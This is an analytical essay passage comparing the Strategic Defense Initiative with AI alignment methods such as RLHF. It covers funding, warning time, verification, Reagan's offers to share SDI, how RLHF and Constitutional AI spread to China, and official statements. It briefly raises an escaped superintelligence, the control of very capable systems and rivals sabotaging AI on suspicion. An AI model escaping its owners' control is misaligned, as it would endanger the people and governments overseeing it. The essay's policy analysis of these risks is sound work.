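A laser harms a rival by destroying something the rival owns, whereas RLHF makes its owner's software better at writing, programming and answering questions, so the rival falls behind. The Soviets could plan specific countermeasures to a laser, such as hardened satellites or weapons to shoot it down, but the only way to counter better software in widespread use is to have better software too.

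The two also differ in how they are funded. According to Yonas, in *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Oleg Baklanov, who ran the Soviet space industry and later the whole military-industrial complex, expected SDI to waste enormous sums. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records Gorbachev laughing, on the second day at Reykjavik, that some people thought he was encouraging SDI in order to increase the American defense burden. No rival can hope that alignment will be a similar burden, because customers pay for aligned models. RLHF also does not depend on Congress, whereas Reagan's advisers constantly feared that Congress would cut SDI's budget.

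The general AI capability that alignment methods produce is likely to last longer than a weapons program and spread into more of the economy, but it is less frightening in a crisis. A commander who loses contact with his warning satellites has minutes to decide what is happening, while a foreign company's release of a better AI assistant doesn't force anyone to make that kind of decision.

### Warning

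Both superpowers expected years of warning about space weapons. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* records Robert Gates of the CIA saying at the White House in 1987 that the Soviets would have no space-based defenses until well into the 1990s. Before Reykjavik, Gorbachev's advisers had told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defense, and they expected full-scale American development of X-ray lasers and other exotic weapons in the second half of the 1990s. According to Velikhov, the most alarmed Soviet experts thought the Americans would deploy something by 1990, which still left more than three years.

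This may be why Gorbachev could tell Reagan that SDI was "at present" of no military concern, and why he cared so much about confining it to the laboratory for ten years. His military advisers wanted that time to do similar work.

The Soviets had years of warning but poor information. Gorbachev told Reagan that the Americans had made breakthroughs in one or two areas and that Moscow knew which ones. Yonas, who was in a position to know, thought the program had few technical accomplishments in 1986. In 2014, Shultz told him that Gorbachev had been convinced the technology already worked. Yonas suspects that bogus technical data planted by the CIA contributed to the panic, but this is a guess.

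An alignment method gives far less warning than an SDI component, because a company can test one in days and apply it to a finished model within weeks. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's point that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, but AI may have moved on before negotiators finish talking. Gorbachev's laboratory limit would also be nearly useless for AI. A laser that works in a laboratory still has to fly, find its target and survive in orbit, whereas a model that works there is already finished, and its owner only has to copy it onto more computers.

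A rival with so little warning would have to commit sabotage on suspicion alone or miss its chance. This is more dangerous than the Soviet position, since Moscow could spend years studying countermeasures it never deployed.

### What a rival can see

A missile defense in orbit is hard to hide. One of Carter's designs needed about 10,000 tons of laser fuel in space. The tests were also visible, which was awkward for the Americans. In 1987 Weinberger, the secretary of defense, complained that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty forced him to plan interceptor tests to miss. Shultz asked what would happen if one hit, and Reagan wondered whether they should say they had intended to miss.

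State Department officials thought they could base a rule on this visibility. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* of February 1987 describes an option under which the two countries would have set thresholds for a laser's power and mirror size and for an interceptor's speed, and allowed unrestricted testing below them. Weinberger did not want to negotiate over watts, and Kenneth Adelman, the arms control director, called the option unverifiable. Adelman may have been right, but negotiators at least had physical quantities to discuss.

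Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used neutron measurements to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the SS-20, which a treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it did not. AI has no comparable test. Fujimoto and Benz judge that interpretability is still too immature to produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, whereas the Soviets could not test an SDI laser, but a government may be using a version that refuses far fewer requests.

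### What already does the second job better

Reagan and the Heritage Foundation paper both argued that nuclear weapons were already better than lasers for striking ground targets. The argument does not work for satellites. A nuclear explosion in space can disable them, as the American test Starfish Prime did in 1962, but it can disable the attacker's satellites as well as the enemy's.

Ordinary capability research can substitute for alignment methods as a source of capability. As in the toy example of sabotage, a rival should care only about the extra power it faces because of alignment methods, which for RLHF is probably small. But ordinary research does not make a system obedient, so it may produce one that its owner is afraid to use.

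Nuclear weapons are also harder to use than lasers, since a government may be more willing to use a weapon that does less damage. In both cases the substitute is stronger but harder to use, which is perhaps the closest parallel between lasers and alignment methods. The existence of a stronger substitute is therefore less reassuring than it first appears.

### Reagan's offer to share SDI

Reagan thought he could end Soviet fears by sharing the shield with the Soviets. He made the offer at Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find it credible, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. A June 1986 proposal in White House files, excerpted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, was more specific. Either side would share its system once both had witnessed tests showing that it worked, and eventually all "responsible nations" would have it.

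At Reykjavik, Reagan offered to sign a treaty at once that committed the United States to share the benefits of defense when both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take this seriously, because the Americans would not give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, and sharing high technology would be a "second American Revolution." Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think the President knew what the project contained.

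Reagan tried again the next morning. He said the United States would share its research out of self-interest, and that technology open to everyone would threaten no one. He did not persuade Gorbachev. A newspaper account repeated in the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot* quotes Gorbachev as saying, "You don't even share oil and gas technology with us."

Gorbachev had good reason to doubt the offer to share SDI. At the White House meeting in February 1987, Reagan suggested an international SDI with an international group to monitor it. When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement, Reagan said, "Hell no!" Nitze warned that the Soviets would try to control the group by filling it with people they could influence. Weinberger remarked that the idea of sharing had "always scared the pants off some." Shultz reminded his colleagues that they were offering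 to share "the benefits of SDI, not the technology." In his view, the world would share the benefits through the abolition of ballistic missiles.

Reagan had also cited an older offer as proof of American good faith, the proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear weapons under international control. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviets rejected that plan because they thought it would cement American dominance. In both cases the side that was ahead made the offer and would decide when the conditions for sharing had been met.

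### Why sharing the tool shares the power

If a shield can only stop missiles, a country that gives one to its rival loses an advantage, but both are then protected. If the shield's lasers can also destroy satellites, the rival can use them to destroy the giver's satellites, including the giver's own lasers. Whoever fires first then removes both the other's shield and its best weapon in space. Reagan's principle that technology open to everyone threatens no one fails here, because two sets of lasers might be less stable than one.

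Because the lasers could be used for attack as well as defense, the United States had a reason to break its promise, and Gorbachev had a reason to expect that it would, even if he believed Reagan was sincere.

Shultz's distinction was a way around the problem, since an owner can share protection while keeping the machine. But the recipient then depends on the owner's goodwill, which the Soviets wanted to avoid. Yonas made a more modest proposal to share the sensors, through a jointly managed system for detecting missile launches. This would have reassured both countries and given neither a new weapon, though launch data can be somewhat useful to an attacker. In AI, sharing the benefits would mean letting foreigners use a model without giving them its parameters, and sharing the sensors would mean joint evaluations. Publishing the method corresponds to sharing the technology, and American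 companies published it without any treaty.

### How RLHF reached China

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind publish the core method, having taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments |
| March 2022 | OpenAI publishes the InstructGPT procedure |
| April 2022 | Anthropic publishes its own RLHF results, along with many of its human comparisons |
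| March 2023 | Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu release ChatGLM-6B, and Baidu launches Ernie Bot, both with RLHF |
| October 2023 | Peking University researchers publish Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm separately |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek reports using Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had published two years earlier, to train its V3 model |

Chinese companies were offering chatbots trained with RLHF a year after the InstructGPT paper and less than four months after ChatGPT. They could rely on public papers, whereas Gorbachev had only Reagan's promise to share SDI technology.

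Developers who adopted an alignment method also gained the capability it added. DeepSeek reported that Constitutional AI, which Anthropic had developed to make an assistant harmless, considerably improved V3's scores in subjective evaluations. Chinese military researchers had by then used similar training for ChatBIT. Western developers have also adopted a Chinese method. DeepSeek published GRPO, a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, in February 2024, and they took it up quickly after DeepSeek's R1 model appeared in January 2025. At Reykjavik, Reagan suggested that if the Soviets did better at defense they could give the Americans theirs, and in AI this kind of sharing actually happens.

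Copying an alignment method does not make two countries equal, however, because each applies it to the models it already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country's AI has a usefulness of 10 and another's has 6, and a method makes each 50% more useful. The values become 15 and 9, so the gap grows from 4 to 6. A country short of chips might still resent the publication of a method that helps its rival more.

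The next method may not be public either. In its GPT-4 report, released the same week as ChatGLM-6B, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the training method. Secrecy might not last long, though. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated. Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak even from laboratories as well guarded as Los Alamos. Hatz also cites work on nuclear safety suggesting that countries can share complex safety technologies only through close technical cooperation, which requires trust because it risks exposing sensitive information. RLHF was easy to share because its main idea fits in a paper, but a method for controlling superintelligence might be more like those complex technologies.

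An American offer to share an alignment method with China would in one respect be more believable than Reagan's offer to share SDI. Americans gained little from Soviet safety against missiles, but an escaped Chinese superintelligence could kill Americans, so the United States would have a selfish reason to help China keep control of its AI. The more capability the method adds, the weaker this reason becomes, because sharing it would also strengthen the Chinese military.

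### What officials have said

No Chinese official appears to have called American alignment research a weapon or a pretext for seeking dominance. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China objected instead to technological monopolies and exclusive groups, and also called for keeping AI under human control. Two weeks later, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which supported international research on the safety of the most advanced AI, whereas the Soviet Union would probably not have signed a declaration supporting SDI research.

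The closest thing to an official complaint about a rival's alignment came from the United States. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for evaluating Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. That autumn, a center at the US standards agency reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The US government objected to the values in these models but did not claim that alignment training had made them dangerously capable.

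American officials have also treated safety as a pretext, but they were accusing American companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to protect their position.

Gorbachev's letters therefore have no counterpart yet in AI, but this is only weak evidence that rivals do not care. Reagan announced SDI on television as a national program, which gave Moscow an obvious program to object to, while alignment research is scattered through the papers of private companies. Historians learned from Kataev's archive what Soviet planners thought, and nobody outside China can read the equivalent Chinese records. A Chinese military journal may also have made the accusation without attracting foreign attention.

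### Two cases and their replies

The best argument that alignment's dual character strengthens the analogy is that an AI's obedience protects its owner and threatens rivals by the same means. With SDI, the choice of laser wavelength or a count of satellites might reassure a foreign government, but neither applies to obedience, and sharing the alignment method would spread the power it gives. Alignment also earns money, so unlike SDI it will not end when a legislature loses interest. By this reasoning, a rival has the same complaint the Soviets had about SDI components, but negotiation cannot resolve it.

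A rival would fear an obedient superintelligence mainly because its owner would at last dare to build it. That is a loss of restraint, and it should not be counted again as added power. Apart from obedience, methods like RLHF add everyday usefulness. Governments have had since 2022 to complain about that, whereas the Soviets accused Reagan almost immediately, when SDI had no hardware.

The strongest argument that dual character weakens the analogy is that usefulness made alignment an ordinary commercial technology. The Soviets feared a shield that only the Americans would have. Companies publish useful methods to win customers and attract researchers, and competitors copy them. This helped RLHF spread and left no country with a monopoly on it. A method that only prevented disasters might have stayed in a few laboratories.

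This depends on the next method spreading as RLHF did. A year's delay mattered little for chatbots in 2023, but it could matter a great deal if the first country to control a very capable system immediately used it for AI research. A rival that obtained the method a year later would then be applying it to a much weaker model.
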